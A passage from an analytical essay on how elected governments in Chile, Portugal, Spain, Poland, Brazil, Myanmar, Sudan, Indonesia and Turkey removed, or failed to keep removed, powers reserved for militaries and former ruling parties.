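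Pinochet could block any deal because the junta still had the power to amend the constitution, and at first he wanted no changes. But National Renewal, the more moderate of the two right-wing parties allied with him, had to fight elections and did not want to defend the harshest clauses. It drew up joint proposals with the Concertación. The heads of the air force and police were also willing to talk. Pinochet would be in a weaker position after the handover, so he had a reason to settle while he could still set the terms.

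The opposition gained twelve more elected senators, an end to the ban on Marxist parties and the two-Congress rule, and a fourth civilian on the Security Council, which ended the military's majority there. Fuentes (2011) explains in *A Matter of the Few* that, in exchange, the threshold for changing the amendment chapter rose to two thirds, so a smaller majority could no longer rewrite the amendment rules. Rules on military pensions, retirement and budgets moved under organic laws, which a simple majority could not change.

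*You Win Some, You Lose Some* (Heiss and Navia, 2007) describes the 1989 constitutional reforms as a trade in which the military gave up some of its supervision of politics and got more independence in its own affairs. The opposition could accept or reject the final package but not change it. On 30 July 1989, 85.7 per cent of voters approved the package, according to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*.

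The Concertación might have got more by holding out. Montes and Vial think that Pinochet probably could not have stopped the transition by then, but that fear made the opposition's leaders too cautious. They also suggest that the leaders settled partly because they wanted to keep inflation low and investors calm once in government, and could blame a hostile Senate when they postponed expensive social demands.

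### Pinochet leaves the army

Pinochet's own constitution set the date by which he had to leave the army, so nobody had to negotiate his departure. He retired in March 1998 and took the lifelong Senate seat that the constitution gave to former presidents who had served at least six years. That October, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge.

No one in Chile could veto Pinochet's arrest. Frei's government argued for his return on grounds of sovereignty, and the armed forces protested but stayed under its authority. Pinochet's successor as army commander, Ricardo Izurieta, was trying to modernise the army and improve its reputation. Army officers depended on the government for their careers and equipment, and had less and less to gain from defending Pinochet's record. He returned to Chile in 2000, and a Chilean court later found him mentally unfit for trial.

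The amnesty lost most of its force through court rulings, without a vote in Congress. A 1997 reform had enlarged the Supreme Court and changed how its judges were appointed. The court came to accept that a disappearance was an ongoing kidnapping if no body had been found, so an amnesty for past crimes could not cover it. Meanwhile, the right, which had the most reason to object to such prosecutions, was distancing itself from Pinochet. Its presidential candidate, Joaquín Lavín, met relatives of the disappeared during his campaign and lost the runoff to Lagos by only about three points.

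### The right gives up its veto in 2005

In July 2000, senators from both right-wing parties introduced a bill to abolish the appointed seats that their side had defended for a decade. By then those seats were passing to their opponents. A Concertación president now filled two of them directly. The Supreme Court and the Security Council filled the rest, and more and more of their members owed their jobs to Concertación presidents. Frei had also just become a senator for life, and Lagos stood to become one in 2006 unless the rules changed. Montes and Vial argue that the right by then had the most to gain from abolition.

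*Shifting the Status Quo* (Fuentes 2015) likewise attributes the right's change of position to short-term calculations about the balance of power. Fuentes's earlier article also stresses reputation, since politicians may accept a reform because they expect voters to reward them for it. The dates fit both explanations, as Frei took his lifelong seat in the same year that Lavín nearly won the presidency by keeping his distance from Pinochet. But reputation alone does not explain why the right fought to keep the two-seat constituencies, which still favoured it. Leaving them out of the negotiations made it easier for the right to accept the other reforms.

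The 2005 reform made the Senate fully elected and allowed the president to dismiss commanders. The Security Council became an advisory body that officers could no longer summon, and it lost its power to choose judges. The reform also gave every state institution the duty to guarantee the institutional order, which had previously belonged to the military. The commanders put up little resistance.

Frei had been unable to remove Stange, but in December 2018 President Sebastián Piñera used the new authority to remove the police chief, Hermes Soto, during a scandal over the police killing of a young Mapuche man.

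### Elections, copper and two rejected constitutions

The two-seat constituencies lasted until 2015. The right could block a change as long as it held more than two fifths of either house and voted together. After the 2013 election, it held only slightly more than two fifths of each. President Michelle Bachelet's coalition came close to three fifths and made up the difference with independents and a few defectors from the right. The new law introduced larger constituencies with proportional representation. It also raised the number of deputies from 120 to 155 and of senators from 38 to 50, so fewer sitting members risked losing their seats.

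Congress repealed the copper law in 2019. The right again had the votes to prevent it, but Piñera, a president of the right, had proposed a replacement in 2011 and signed the repeal. The law had become hard to defend after journalists revealed in 2015 that army officers had stolen money from the copper fund. The armed forces had long included some of the leading advocates of new financing rules, as Martínez Sarrasague noted in 2008. Copper income rises and falls with the world price, which makes it an awkward way to pay for equipment that takes years to buy. Elected officials now approve multi-year funding for military equipment, and the levy on Codelco goes to the treasury during its long phase-out.

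By then many Chileans wanted to replace the constitution altogether. Bachelet had tried and failed to do so. After mass protests in October 2019, the right agreed to a referendum, and in 2020 Chileans voted overwhelmingly to write a new constitution. An elected convention wrote one, and 62 per cent of voters rejected it in September 2022. Alemán and Navia (2023), in *Chile’s Failed Constitution*, blame a radical draft and an amateurish convention. *How not to write a constitution* puts more weight on how the convention worked, including the dominance of independents and the unusually small number of right-wing members.

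The right had fewer than a third of the convention's seats, so the other members could write the text without its support. A second elected body tried again in 2023, when the right had more than three fifths of the seats and could write the text without the left. In December, 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft too. Many on the left voted to keep the existing constitution, which Pinochet's government had written, because they thought the new draft was worse.

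### What remains in 2026

*If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?*, a defence of gradual reform, counts 43 amendments to the constitution since the return of democracy. In 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for amendments to four sevenths, and in 2023 it lowered the threshold for organic laws to a majority of all members. These changes removed most of the protection the junta had given its rules.

The military's remaining privileges are small by comparison. Commanders still propose promotions and serve fixed terms, though the president can cut a term short after giving reasons to Congress. The Security Council remains as an advisory body. Congress has not repealed the 1978 amnesty, but courts have mostly stopped applying it.

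The junta made the central bank independent in 1989 and it remains so, but it no longer looks like a reserved domain. The constitutional convention of 2021–22 leaned well to the left and had no reason to fear the army, yet its draft kept the bank independent.

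## How other elected governments removed reserved powers

Chile's right-wing parties gave up their veto in the Senate only after the appointed seats began to help their opponents. Elected governments in Portugal, Spain, Poland and Brazil also removed powers that military officers or former ruling parties had kept, each in a different way. The fastest removal took about eighteen months and the slowest more than thirty-five years.

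### Portugal: amending the constitution

In Portugal, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship held the reserved powers. In April 1974, middle-ranking officers worn out by a colonial war seized power and promised elections within a year. Less than three weeks later, a new law took the armed forces out of the government's control and let them run themselves.

In March 1975, after a former president's failed coup, the officers met at night and created a Council of the Revolution. Most of those present also wanted to cancel or postpone the elections. Castaño explains in *A pacted transition* (2024) that the political parties were so afraid the elections would not be held that they signed a pact accepting almost everything the officers asked for. The radical officers then urged people to cast blank ballots, but only 7 per cent of ballots were blank or spoiled.

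Moderate officers defeated the radicals that November, and the two largest parties threatened to leave the government unless the pact changed. A second pact followed in February 1976, and the constitution adopted in April put it into law. The Council, made up entirely of officers, could strike down legislation as unconstitutional. It also made military law, approved military treaties and decided who became a general. *La Constitución y las Fuerzas Armadas* (Freitas do Amaral, 1988) describes the defence minister of those years as merely a link between the government and the armed forces. The chiefs of staff wrote the military budget, and parliament passed it without debate or changes.

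But the second pact gave the parties a way to abolish the Council. After a first four-year term, a newly elected parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority, and the Council had no vote on the amendments.

The parties were slow to use this power because they disagreed about the economy. The Democratic Alliance, a right-of-centre coalition, won 134 of the 250 seats in 1980, so it needed the Socialists to supply the more than thirty extra votes required for two thirds. Both wanted to abolish the Council. The Alliance also wanted to remove the constitution's commitment to socialism and its ban on selling nationalised companies, but the Socialists wanted to keep both. The Alliance hoped to bypass the Socialists with a referendum, but its candidate lost the presidential election that December. It left the economic clauses mostly unchanged, and parliament did not lift the ban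 until 1989.

General António Ramalho Eanes, president since 1976, won that election. He was also chief of the general staff and chairman of the Council, and he used all three posts to separate the Council from the troops. In August 1976 he made five Council members who also held military posts choose which position to keep. Two left the Council and three stayed, although he let one of those three keep his command in Lisbon. He also took over the appointment of the service chiefs. Castaño's *The military and democratic consolidation* uses the Council's minutes to show that its founding members complained for years about their loss of influence, while the service chiefs wanted the army out of politics.

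The Council did little with its powers. It rejected only eight of the 271 promotions to general that the services proposed, and it sent laws back to parliament only twice in six years, according to Carrilho's *Da consolidação tutelada ao predomínio civil democrático*. Parliament had the right to legislate on defence throughout those years but never did, so this record is only limited evidence that the Council was weak.

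By 1982 the main dispute was over who would control the armed forces once the Council had gone. Eanes, the Council, some of the chiefs of staff and the Communist Party wanted the armed forces to answer only to the president. The Socialists and the Alliance wanted the government to control them. In a 1980 deal to support Eanes's re-election, the Socialists had promised him that they would not propose limits on his powers, but they now agreed to such limits. The Communists and several Council members urged him to dissolve parliament, which would have stopped the amendment. He disliked the amendment but let it go ahead, and it passed in August with 195 votes.

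Castaño gives Eanes much of the credit for this outcome, which seems fair even though Eanes opposed part of the settlement. Because of changes he made in 1976, most of the Council members who objected in 1982 no longer commanded troops.

A defence law followed in December. Officers still controlled promotions up to colonel. The chiefs of staff chose the generals, subject to approval by a mixed council of politicians and officers. The chiefs also kept a long list of administrative powers, which the minister could not simply take back because the law gave them directly to the chiefs. Freitas do Amaral, who praises the law as balanced, drafted it as defence minister. Eanes remained president until 1986, when a civilian succeeded him.

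### Spain: Franco's own parliament and a failed coup

Spanish officers had no equivalent of Portugal's Council of the Revolution. When Franco died in November 1975, his fundamental laws and the generals who believed in them protected the regime. Changing those laws required a referendum and the approval of the Cortes, a parliament whose members had never won a free election.

Adolfo Suárez, whom King Juan Carlos appointed prime minister in July 1976, used this procedure to replace the Cortes with an elected parliament. In November the Cortes approved his reform by 425 votes to 59. Many of its members hoped for careers under the new system, and the proposal came from the government of a king Franco had chosen. They had also watched Portugal's revolution, and Castaño cites research suggesting that it pushed Spain's leaders towards a negotiated transition. In December, 94 per cent of voters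 approved the reform.

Suárez had reassured senior officers in September, and many of them believed he had promised to keep the Communist Party illegal. He legalised it the following April. The navy minister resigned. The army's leaders publicly expressed their disgust but accepted the decision.

Suárez's deputy for defence, General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, merged the three service ministries into one in 1977 and promoted reformers over more senior officers. Many of the officers he passed over hated him for it. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed the lower house and held its members at gunpoint, while a general sent tanks into Valencia. The king telephoned regional commanders and then went on television to order the armed forces to uphold the constitution, and the coup collapsed the next day.

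A military court gave one of the leading plotters, General Alfonso Armada, six years in prison. The government appealed, and in 1983 the civilian Supreme Court raised his sentence to thirty years.

Politicians remained cautious at first after the coup. That summer the two largest parties agreed to slow the transfer of powers to Spain's regions, which many officers saw as a threat to national unity. Valenzuela would have expected such a concession. But would-be plotters had learned that most commanders would not follow them and that they might spend decades in prison.

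Spain's Socialists won 202 of the 350 seats in the lower house in October 1982. They needed only 176 votes to change the law on military command, so fear of the army had been a greater obstacle than any voting rule. A 1984 law put the prime minister and defence minister in charge of the armed forces and turned the joint chiefs, previously the highest military command, into advisers. Narcís Serra, a civilian, ran the defence ministry for more than eight years. A 1989 law gave the ministry more control over promotions and made them depend less on seniority.

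The officers kept some protection. A 1977 amnesty covered crimes by Franco's officials, but it did not reinstate a group of officers whom the army had expelled for secretly organising in favour of democracy. They could not return until 1986.

### Poland: a guaranteed majority that changed sides

Poland's communist leaders tried to guarantee themselves a parliamentary majority. In the Round Table agreement of April 1989, they and the opposition movement Solidarity reserved 299 of the 460 seats (65 per cent) in the lower house, the Sejm, for the Communist Party and its allies. Anyone could compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The two houses together would elect a powerful president, and both sides expected him to be the party's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski.

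Overriding the Senate required two thirds of the Sejm, or 307 votes if everyone attended, so the communist side was eight votes short. It presumably expected to win at least a few of the contested seats. In June, Solidarity won all 161 contested seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

Voters also left some of the Sejm's reserved seats empty. The authorities had put 35 prominent figures on an unopposed national list, but each still needed half the vote, and only two got it. Solidarity let the government change the rules between rounds so that the communist coalition could fill the empty seats, and the coalition received exactly the 65 per cent of seats it had negotiated.

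The Communist Party itself held only 173 seats. Two smaller parties that had obeyed it for decades, the United Peasant Party and the Democratic Party, held 76 and 27. After the June election, their politicians had good reason to fear that voters would punish them next time if they stayed with the communists. In August, Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, offered them a coalition. Solidarity and the two parties together had 161 + 76 + 27 = 264 seats, well above the 231 needed for a majority, so the quota no longer protected the Communist Party even though it still existed.

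Jaruzelski had become president in July with one vote more than he needed, partly because some Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots. The new prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, left communist generals in charge of the interior and defence ministries. The Round Table agreement did not require this, but Poland was still in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and Mazowiecki wanted to reassure Moscow and the Polish security forces.

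The party dissolved itself in January 1990, and both generals left the government in July. Jaruzelski then agreed to end his six-year term early, and Wałęsa won the presidential election that December, eighteen months after the first vote. The Sejm elected under the quota sat until fully free elections in October 1991.

Jaruzelski had crushed Solidarity with martial law in 1981 and still controlled the army in 1989. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not use force to keep communist governments in power, and another crackdown would not have repaired the economy. The communists therefore had few credible threats to make once their allies left.

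The army kept its independence for longer. At a lunch in 1994, senior generals told President Wałęsa that they had no confidence in the defence minister, and Wałęsa used this to have the minister dismissed. A law passed in December 1995 finally put the general staff firmly under the ministry.

### Brazil: a court rejects military arbitration

An elected assembly wrote Brazil's 1988 constitution three years after the generals left office, but the armed forces successfully lobbied for a role as guarantors. Valenzuela quotes Article 142, under which the armed forces guarantee the constitutional powers and "by the initiative of any one of these powers, law and order". Some lawyers read this as letting the military settle disputes between the president, Congress and the courts. Supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who became president in 2019, often made this argument.

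Amending the article would require a three-fifths majority in each of two votes in both houses of Congress. The Supreme Court could reject the reading by a simple majority of its eleven judges. In 2020 one judge, Luiz Fux, ruled provisionally that the armed forces had no such power to arbitrate, and in April 2024 the full court unanimously agreed.

Between those rulings, Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The army and air force commanders later testified that he had talked to them about ways to overturn the result and that they had refused to take part. On 8 January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. It is hard to know how much Fux's ruling mattered to the commanders. They may have refused because they respected the law, or because they thought a coup would fail.

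In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro, three retired generals and a former navy commander of attempting a coup. UOL's *STF condena militares pela 1ª vez a até 26 anos* (2025) reported that the court had never convicted officers of the highest rank. Bolsonaro was sentenced to 27 years and three months in prison. Despite his earlier ruling, Fux voted to acquit Bolsonaro.

Congress has since tried to shorten the punishment by passing a bill that would stop judges from adding together sentences for related crimes against democracy and let prisoners move to less restrictive conditions sooner. Lula vetoed it because he thought it would encourage further threats to democracy. According to Infobae's *En otra derrota para Lula, el Congreso de Brasil avaló la rebaja* (2026), Congress overrode the veto on 30 April by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate.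 Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversees the coup cases, suspended the law nine days later.

On 4 December 2026, Moraes himself voted to uphold it, arguing that it changes how courts calculate sentences but does not erase convictions. The Rio Times' *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law* (2026) reported that three more judges had joined him by that afternoon. Two more votes would make a majority. Voting closes on 15 December, though any judge can delay the result into 2027.

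Estado de Minas' *Dosimetria, indulto e anistia* (2026) cites an estimate that the law would cut Bolsonaro's wait for a less restrictive prison regime from about seven years to two years and three months. He has been under house arrest on health grounds since March. Lula won re-election this year, but Bolsonaro's party made large gains in Congress and may push for a full amnesty. An amnesty would greatly reduce the punishment that future coup plotters would expect.

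The convicted officers have not yet lost their ranks, because only a military court can take them away. Ten of the court's fifteen judges are officers. Gazeta's *STM recebe pedido de expulsão de Bolsonaro e militares condenados* (2026) reports that one of the convicted generals, Augusto Heleno, taught two of the judges at the military academy, and that others served with or under the defendants. According to Brasil 247's *Ministros do STM querem blindar militares condenados por tentativa de golpe*, one judge said privately that declaring Heleno unworthy would mean declaring the army unworthy. The cases will probably come to trial in 2027. Until then, all five men continue to draw military pay, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Julgamento de Bolsonaro e militares golpistas no STM é adiado para 2027* (2026).

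The ambiguous sentence is also still in the constitution, so a future court could read it differently.

### Turning an opportunity into institutions

Each of these governments had a period when the army or the old ruling party was unusually weak. Trinkunas (2000) argues in *Crafting Civilian Control in Emerging Democracies* that a transition gives elected leaders this kind of leverage over the military, and that they need to use it to build institutions that shift power permanently. The institutions Venezuela built after 1958 were weak. They helped its government survive two coup attempts in 1992 but did not prevent the attempts.

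*Crafting Civilian Control of the Military in Venezuela* (Trinkunas, 2005) develops the argument and adds a second requirement, capacity, meaning political leadership, resources and civilian experts who work specifically on defence. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Crafting Civilian Control of the Military in Venezuela* objects that no Venezuelan government in the book had much capacity, so those cases cannot show what a high-capacity government would achieve.

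| Country | What protected the reserved powers | Who could remove them | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | A four-year wait, then a two-thirds vote | Socialists and the Alliance together | 6 years from the constitution | Most control over promotions |
| Spain | Franco's laws, then fear of a coup | The Cortes and voters, then an elected majority | 8 years from Franco's death to the 1984 law | The 1977 amnesty |
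| Poland | Reserved seats and loyal allies | The Communist Party's two allies | 18 months from the first election to a new president | An independent general staff until 1995 |
| Brazil | An ambiguous clause and a three-fifths rule | The Supreme Court | 35 years from the constitution | The clause and the military court |

Spain's government had both leverage and capacity. The Socialists had a large majority and faced discredited plotters, and the same civilian minister spent eight years changing how the defence ministry worked. Poland's government had even more leverage in 1989, but few civilians knew anything about defence, which helps explain why the general staff stayed independent for years after the communists lost power.

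Brazil created a civilian-led defence ministry only in 1999. After the January 2023 attack on government buildings in Brasília, its government had leverage over the military, but judges took most of the action. Judges can punish officers for a particular crime and reject a false reading of the constitution, but they cannot train civilian defence experts or change how officers are promoted. Portugal did better by passing its defence law within four months of abolishing the Council of the Revolution.

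### Other explanations

Comparing the four governments can show which conditions were unnecessary for success, and which were present for years without having much effect. Because all four succeeded at least partly, the comparison cannot show which conditions reliably produce success.

European integration and NATO probably helped, but they cannot explain the timing on their own. Portugal helped found NATO in 1949 and belonged to it throughout the dictatorship and the Council's six years under the constitution. Turkey joined in 1952, and its army has overthrown elected governments several times since. Membership did help Portuguese civilians make their case, because they could point out that no other member's armed forces answered only to the head of state. Portugal and Spain also wanted to join the European Community, which accepted only democracies, and both joined in 1986. In Poland the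 communist ministers left while the country was still in the Warsaw Pact, although the later hope of joining NATO strengthened the case for bringing the general staff under control.

Brazil had no comparable organisation to join, and its reform took much longer. It also faced foreign pressure against prosecuting Bolsonaro. In July 2025 the United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing his trial, but the court convicted him two months later.

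Divisions among officers mattered in Portugal, Spain and Brazil. The evidence is strongest for Portugal, because the Council's minutes record the arguments years before parliament abolished the Council. In Spain and Brazil, much of the division became known through the failed coups, so using it to explain why they failed risks circular reasoning. Divided officers can also be dangerous, as Argentina's uprisings showed.

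Civilians did not have to agree on much to remove reserved powers. Portugal's main parties disagreed about the economy and the president's powers, but they could abolish the Council once they had set the economic dispute aside. Castaño objects to describing this as civilians against the military because both sides included civilians and officers. Brazil's politicians are more divided about the army's role. The 318 deputies and 49 senators who voted to shorten the coup sentences were just enough to amend the constitution. A majority of that size could overturn the court's reading of Article 142, though these legislators may not want to give officers more power.

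The weakness of the old ruling party explains Poland best, since the reserved seats were useless to the communists once their allies left. It explains less about Portugal, where the dictatorship's party disappeared in 1974 but the Council survived for years because its power came from the officers who had overthrown the dictatorship. Spain falls in between. A party led by Franco's former ministers won only 16 of the 350 seats in 1977, but Suárez, whose new party won the election, had also served the dictatorship.

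## How negotiated limits were reversed or captured

Spain's 1981 coup failed because most commanders would not follow the plotters. In Myanmar and Sudan, armies that had agreed to share power took it back in coups led by their top commanders. Limits can also fail without violence. Indonesia's elected parliament voted in 2025 to let serving officers hold more civilian posts, a generation after the army had given up most such posts. In Turkey, elected governments won a long struggle for control of the army, but the president who emerged from it became very hard for anyone else to restrain.

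### Myanmar: the veto worked, and the army still took power

Myanmar's generals wrote the 2008 constitution and approved it in a referendum they ran. The constitution lets the army's commander-in-chief fill a quarter of the seats in parliament, 166 out of 664. An amendment needs the votes of "more than seventy-five percent" of all members, according to the English translation in Constitute's *Myanmar 2008*. The 498 elected members make up exactly 75 per cent, so even if they all agree, they need one officer's vote. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Democracy's Dead End* (2020) called this a "calculated Catch-22". For the most sensitive clauses, more than half of all eligible voters must then approve the change in a referendum. If turnout is 70 per cent, that requires more than 71 per cent of those voting to say yes.

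The president must choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs from the commander's list. These ministers can remain serving officers, and the president must consult the commander before dismissing them. Together with the commander and his deputy, they hold five of the eleven seats on the National Defence and Security Council. The army's members of parliament also nominate one of the three candidates for president, and the two losers become vice-presidents with seats on the council. The army is therefore guaranteed at least six seats on the council, which chooses the next commander.

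The commander can take over the whole state only if insurgency, violence or "wrongful forcible means" threaten the country's unity or sovereignty and the president declares an emergency. All legislative, executive and judicial power then passes to the commander for a year, which the president can normally extend twice, by six months each time.

This arrangement suited the army, which expected a friendly president. That looked likely because the army had 166 votes of its own and needed only 167 of the 498 elected members, about a third, for a majority in the vote that chooses the president. Its party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), won easily in 2010, when the opposition boycotted the election.

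The National League for Democracy, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, took part in the 2015 election, and the USDP won only 41 seats. The army had kept a voting system in which the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins the seat. Darin Self, writing for the Global Observatory the day after the 2021 coup, noted that this system gave the League 80 per cent of the elected seats for 57 per cent of the vote.

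The lawyer Ko Ni devised the post above the presidency that the League created for Suu Kyi. Fearon and Francois report that the generals made it known in January 2016 that a coup was possible, and that the retired dictator Than Shwe probably decided against one. Ko Ni later talked about a referendum on a new constitution. In January 2017 a gunman shot him dead at Yangon airport while he was holding his grandson. Police named a former lieutenant colonel as the alleged mastermind, and many people took the murder as a warning.

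After that, the League mostly kept to the official amendment procedure, although it had little chance of success. Parliament had already rejected a proposal in June 2015 to lower the amendment threshold to 70 per cent, with 66.55 per cent of members in favour, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar Lawmakers Vote Down Key Charter Amendment on Military Veto*. In 2020 the League proposed a two-thirds threshold and a civilian majority on the council that chooses the commander, according to Nikkei Asia's *Suu Kyi's party picks preelection fight with Myanmar military*.

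The table shows five of the votes that March. The figure for the army's seats comes from The Irrawaddy's *Untouchable Articles Myanmar's Constitution*, and the others come from ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020). Some seats were empty, so an amendment needed about 490 votes.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
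| Cut the army's share of seats in steps, to 5 per cent after 2030 | The League | 404 |
| Make the three military ministers retire from the army | The League | 413 |
| Abolish the lower house's committee of officers on defence | The League | 412 |
| Bar people with foreign close relatives from being ministers | The army | 225 |
| Reword the rule on choosing regional ministers | The League and the army | 591 |

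The veto worked as its designers intended. The League had a large majority but could not change the army's privileges, and the only proposal in the table that passed the threshold had almost no effect. The army could not pass its own amendments either, because it and its allies had only about 225 votes.

### Why the army did not settle for its veto

The League won an even larger share of the seats in November 2020. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and President Win Myint.

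Only a president could declare an emergency, and President Win Myint later testified that he had refused when officers told him to resign on health grounds. Vice-President Myint Swe, a retired general nominated by the army's members of parliament, became acting president and signed the declaration. The army alleged electoral fraud, which is neither insurgency nor violence, and never produced evidence. It then extended the emergency seven times, until July 2025, for a total of four and a half years, although the constitution normally allows two.

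Fearon and Francois think it implausible that the League provoked the coup by going too far. The League had tried to loosen military families' hold on the economy and had moved local administration out of the army's home affairs ministry, but these were cautious steps. A better explanation is that the army's veto stopped civilians from changing the constitution, but the presidency, the budget and ordinary laws depended on elections, which the army's party kept losing. Under the system the generals had designed, they needed a third of the elected seats, but in 2020 their party won 33, or about 7 per cent.

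The army's power was also fading faster than its leaders had expected, according to CDDRL's *Understanding Elite-Led Democratization and their Limitations*, a summary of a talk by Fearon. A veto over amendments does not slow this decline, because as voters and officials get used to an elected government, they have less reason to fear the army, even if it keeps the same seats and ministries.

Another explanation is personal ambition. The commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire in 2021, and a stronger result for the USDP could have made him president. Self argued that the coup was not simply the result of one man's ambition, because detaining so many people in one night took careful planning and a united army. Self seems right about how the army carried out the coup, but planning and unity explain less about why its commander ordered it. Min Aung Hlaing became president five years later,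 which fits personal ambition at least as well as Self's explanation.

The army's decision left it fighting a wider war. After it killed peaceful protesters, many of their supporters took up arms alongside ethnic minority forces that had been fighting the state for decades. *Myanmar plans April by-election, including in conflict areas* (2026) reports that the civil war has killed an estimated 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million.

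Min Aung Hlaing organised an election in December 2025 and January 2026. People could vote in only 263 of Myanmar's 330 townships, according to WTOP News' *What to know as military-led Myanmar transitions back to an elected government* (2026). The authorities had dissolved the League, and other opposition parties either could not run or refused to. On 3 April parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* (2026). He joined the USDP in September, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026).

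He did obey the constitutional rule that bars the president from commanding the army, and handed that job to a close aide, General Ye Win Oo. The rule may matter if the two men fall out, but so far it has constrained him little.

On 5 November parliament agreed without objection to form a committee to draft 43 constitutional changes he had requested. The list DVB Burmese published the next day includes the clause on appointing the commander-in-chief but leaves out the army's seats, its three ministries, the commander's right to take power and the amendment threshold. The Straits Times' *Myanmar announces by-elections expanding parliament writ* (2026) reported that by-elections will follow in April 2027 and that Suu Kyi remains in detention.

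### Sudan: a date for the generals to step aside

Sudan's generals overthrew the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protests, and then tried to rule alone. In June, security forces killed more than a hundred people at a protest camp in Khartoum. The generals signed an agreement with the civilian opposition that August, under pressure from further protests and foreign governments.

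The agreement created a ruling council of five officers and six civilians. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months of the transition and a civilian for the remaining 18, after which Sudan would hold elections. A peace deal with rebel groups in 2020 restarted the transition period, and people disagreed about whether a civilian would now take over as chair in November 2021 or some time in 2022. On 25 October 2021, before handing over the chair, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan arrested the civilian prime minister and dissolved the council.

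A fixed handover date can make a coup more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose chairing the council is worth 10 a month to the generals, serving under a civilian is worth 4, and ruling after a coup is worth 7, because they would be in charge but foreign aid would stop. They have no reason to stage a coup while they hold the chair, since 10 is more than 7, but after the handover they would have only 4. If a coup is also harder once a civilian is in charge, their best plan is to honour the agreement until shortly before the date and then break it.

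In this example, giving the officers a longer turn only delays the coup. The civilians could raise the 4 by promising officers more after the handover, or lower the 7, perhaps by ensuring that foreign donors would cut off a military government. Both are difficult. Sudan's generals feared losing protection from prosecution for the Khartoum killings, and civilian leaders wanted to take over the army's companies. An amnesty and a guaranteed income might have reassured the officers, but would have meant giving up much of what the protesters had demanded. Donors suspended aid after the coup, but the generals had known this was likely and went ahead anyway.

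The coup's timing fits this reasoning, but Burhan might have acted that autumn even without a deadline. The civilian parties had split, prices had risen sharply, and some former rebels were camped outside the presidential palace calling for the army to take over.

A fixed date does not always have this effect. Pinochet left Chile's army on schedule in 1998, but he had a lifelong Senate seat and the army kept most of its privileges. Sudan's agreement, by contrast, would have taken away the generals' most important protection on a single day.

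Burhan had carried out the coup with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by his deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. In April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war, partly over how soon the paramilitaries should join the army.

### Indonesia: back into government by an ordinary law

Indonesia's army gave up far more than Myanmar's or Sudan's, and it has not tried to take power since. Under President Suharto, who ruled for three decades, it claimed a "dual function" in defence and politics. Officers governed provinces, managed state companies and sat in parliament without standing for election.

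Suharto resigned in May 1998 during an economic crisis and mass protests. Over the next six years, reformers and officers dismantled most of the dual function. They cut the army and police's appointed seats in parliament from 75 to 38 out of 500, then abolished them in 2004. They separated the police from the army and required officers in most civilian jobs to choose between the job and their commission. A 2004 law banned soldiers from party politics and business, and allowed serving officers to hold posts in only ten state institutions, mostly in defence and security.

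Indonesia's generals had less to fear from elections than Myanmar's did. Voters did not see elections as a contest between the army and a single opposition party, and retired officers could win office themselves, as Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono did when he won the presidency in 2004. The army also kept its network of local commands, which reached down to the villages, and many of its businesses survived in some form. Military courts still tried soldiers for ordinary crimes.

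Another former general, Prabowo Subianto, became president in October 2024. In March 2025 parliament amended the 2004 law with every party's support. Activists had interrupted a closed meeting at the Jakarta hotel where legislators worked on the bill, and students protested in several cities.

The amended law lets serving officers work in fourteen institutions, up from ten. The additions include the attorney general's office and the agencies for counterterrorism, disaster response and maritime security. The law also adds cyber defence and the protection of Indonesians abroad to the army's tasks, and it lets senior officers retire later. Officers who want any other civilian job must still leave the army first. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected several challenges to the way parliament had passed the law.

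Indonesia's reformers had protected some limits on the army more strongly than others. A constitutional amendment in 2002 required voters to elect every member of parliament, so bringing back the army's seats would take another amendment. The list of civilian offices open to officers was only in a statute, so a simple majority could lengthen it. The government had also begun to apply the limits less strictly before the law changed. In Prabowo's first months in office, a serving army major was working as cabinet secretary, which critics said the 2004 law did not allow.

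The new law does not restore the dual function, because officers cannot sit in parliament and an elected president and parliament chose to expand the military's role. By Valenzuela's definition, the new posts are not a reserved domain, because politicians granted them without being threatened. But he also warned about armies that politicians are happy to leave alone. An officer in the attorney general's office remains subject to military discipline and, if he commits a crime, to a military court. Each new post also gives the army another interest to defend if a later government wants the post back.

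### Turkey: controlling the army and then everyone else

Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. Between coups it worked through the National Security Council, where the president and four ministers sat with five commanders. The constitution that General Kenan Evren's regime wrote in 1982 required the cabinet to give priority to the council's decisions. This gave the army tutelary power in Valenzuela's sense, since almost anything could count as national security.

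The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership in 1999 and made reducing the army's role a condition for progress. A 2001 amendment gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council and made its decisions advisory. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won the 2002 election. In 2003, the AKP government opened the post of secretary-general to civilians and removed most of the council's staff powers.

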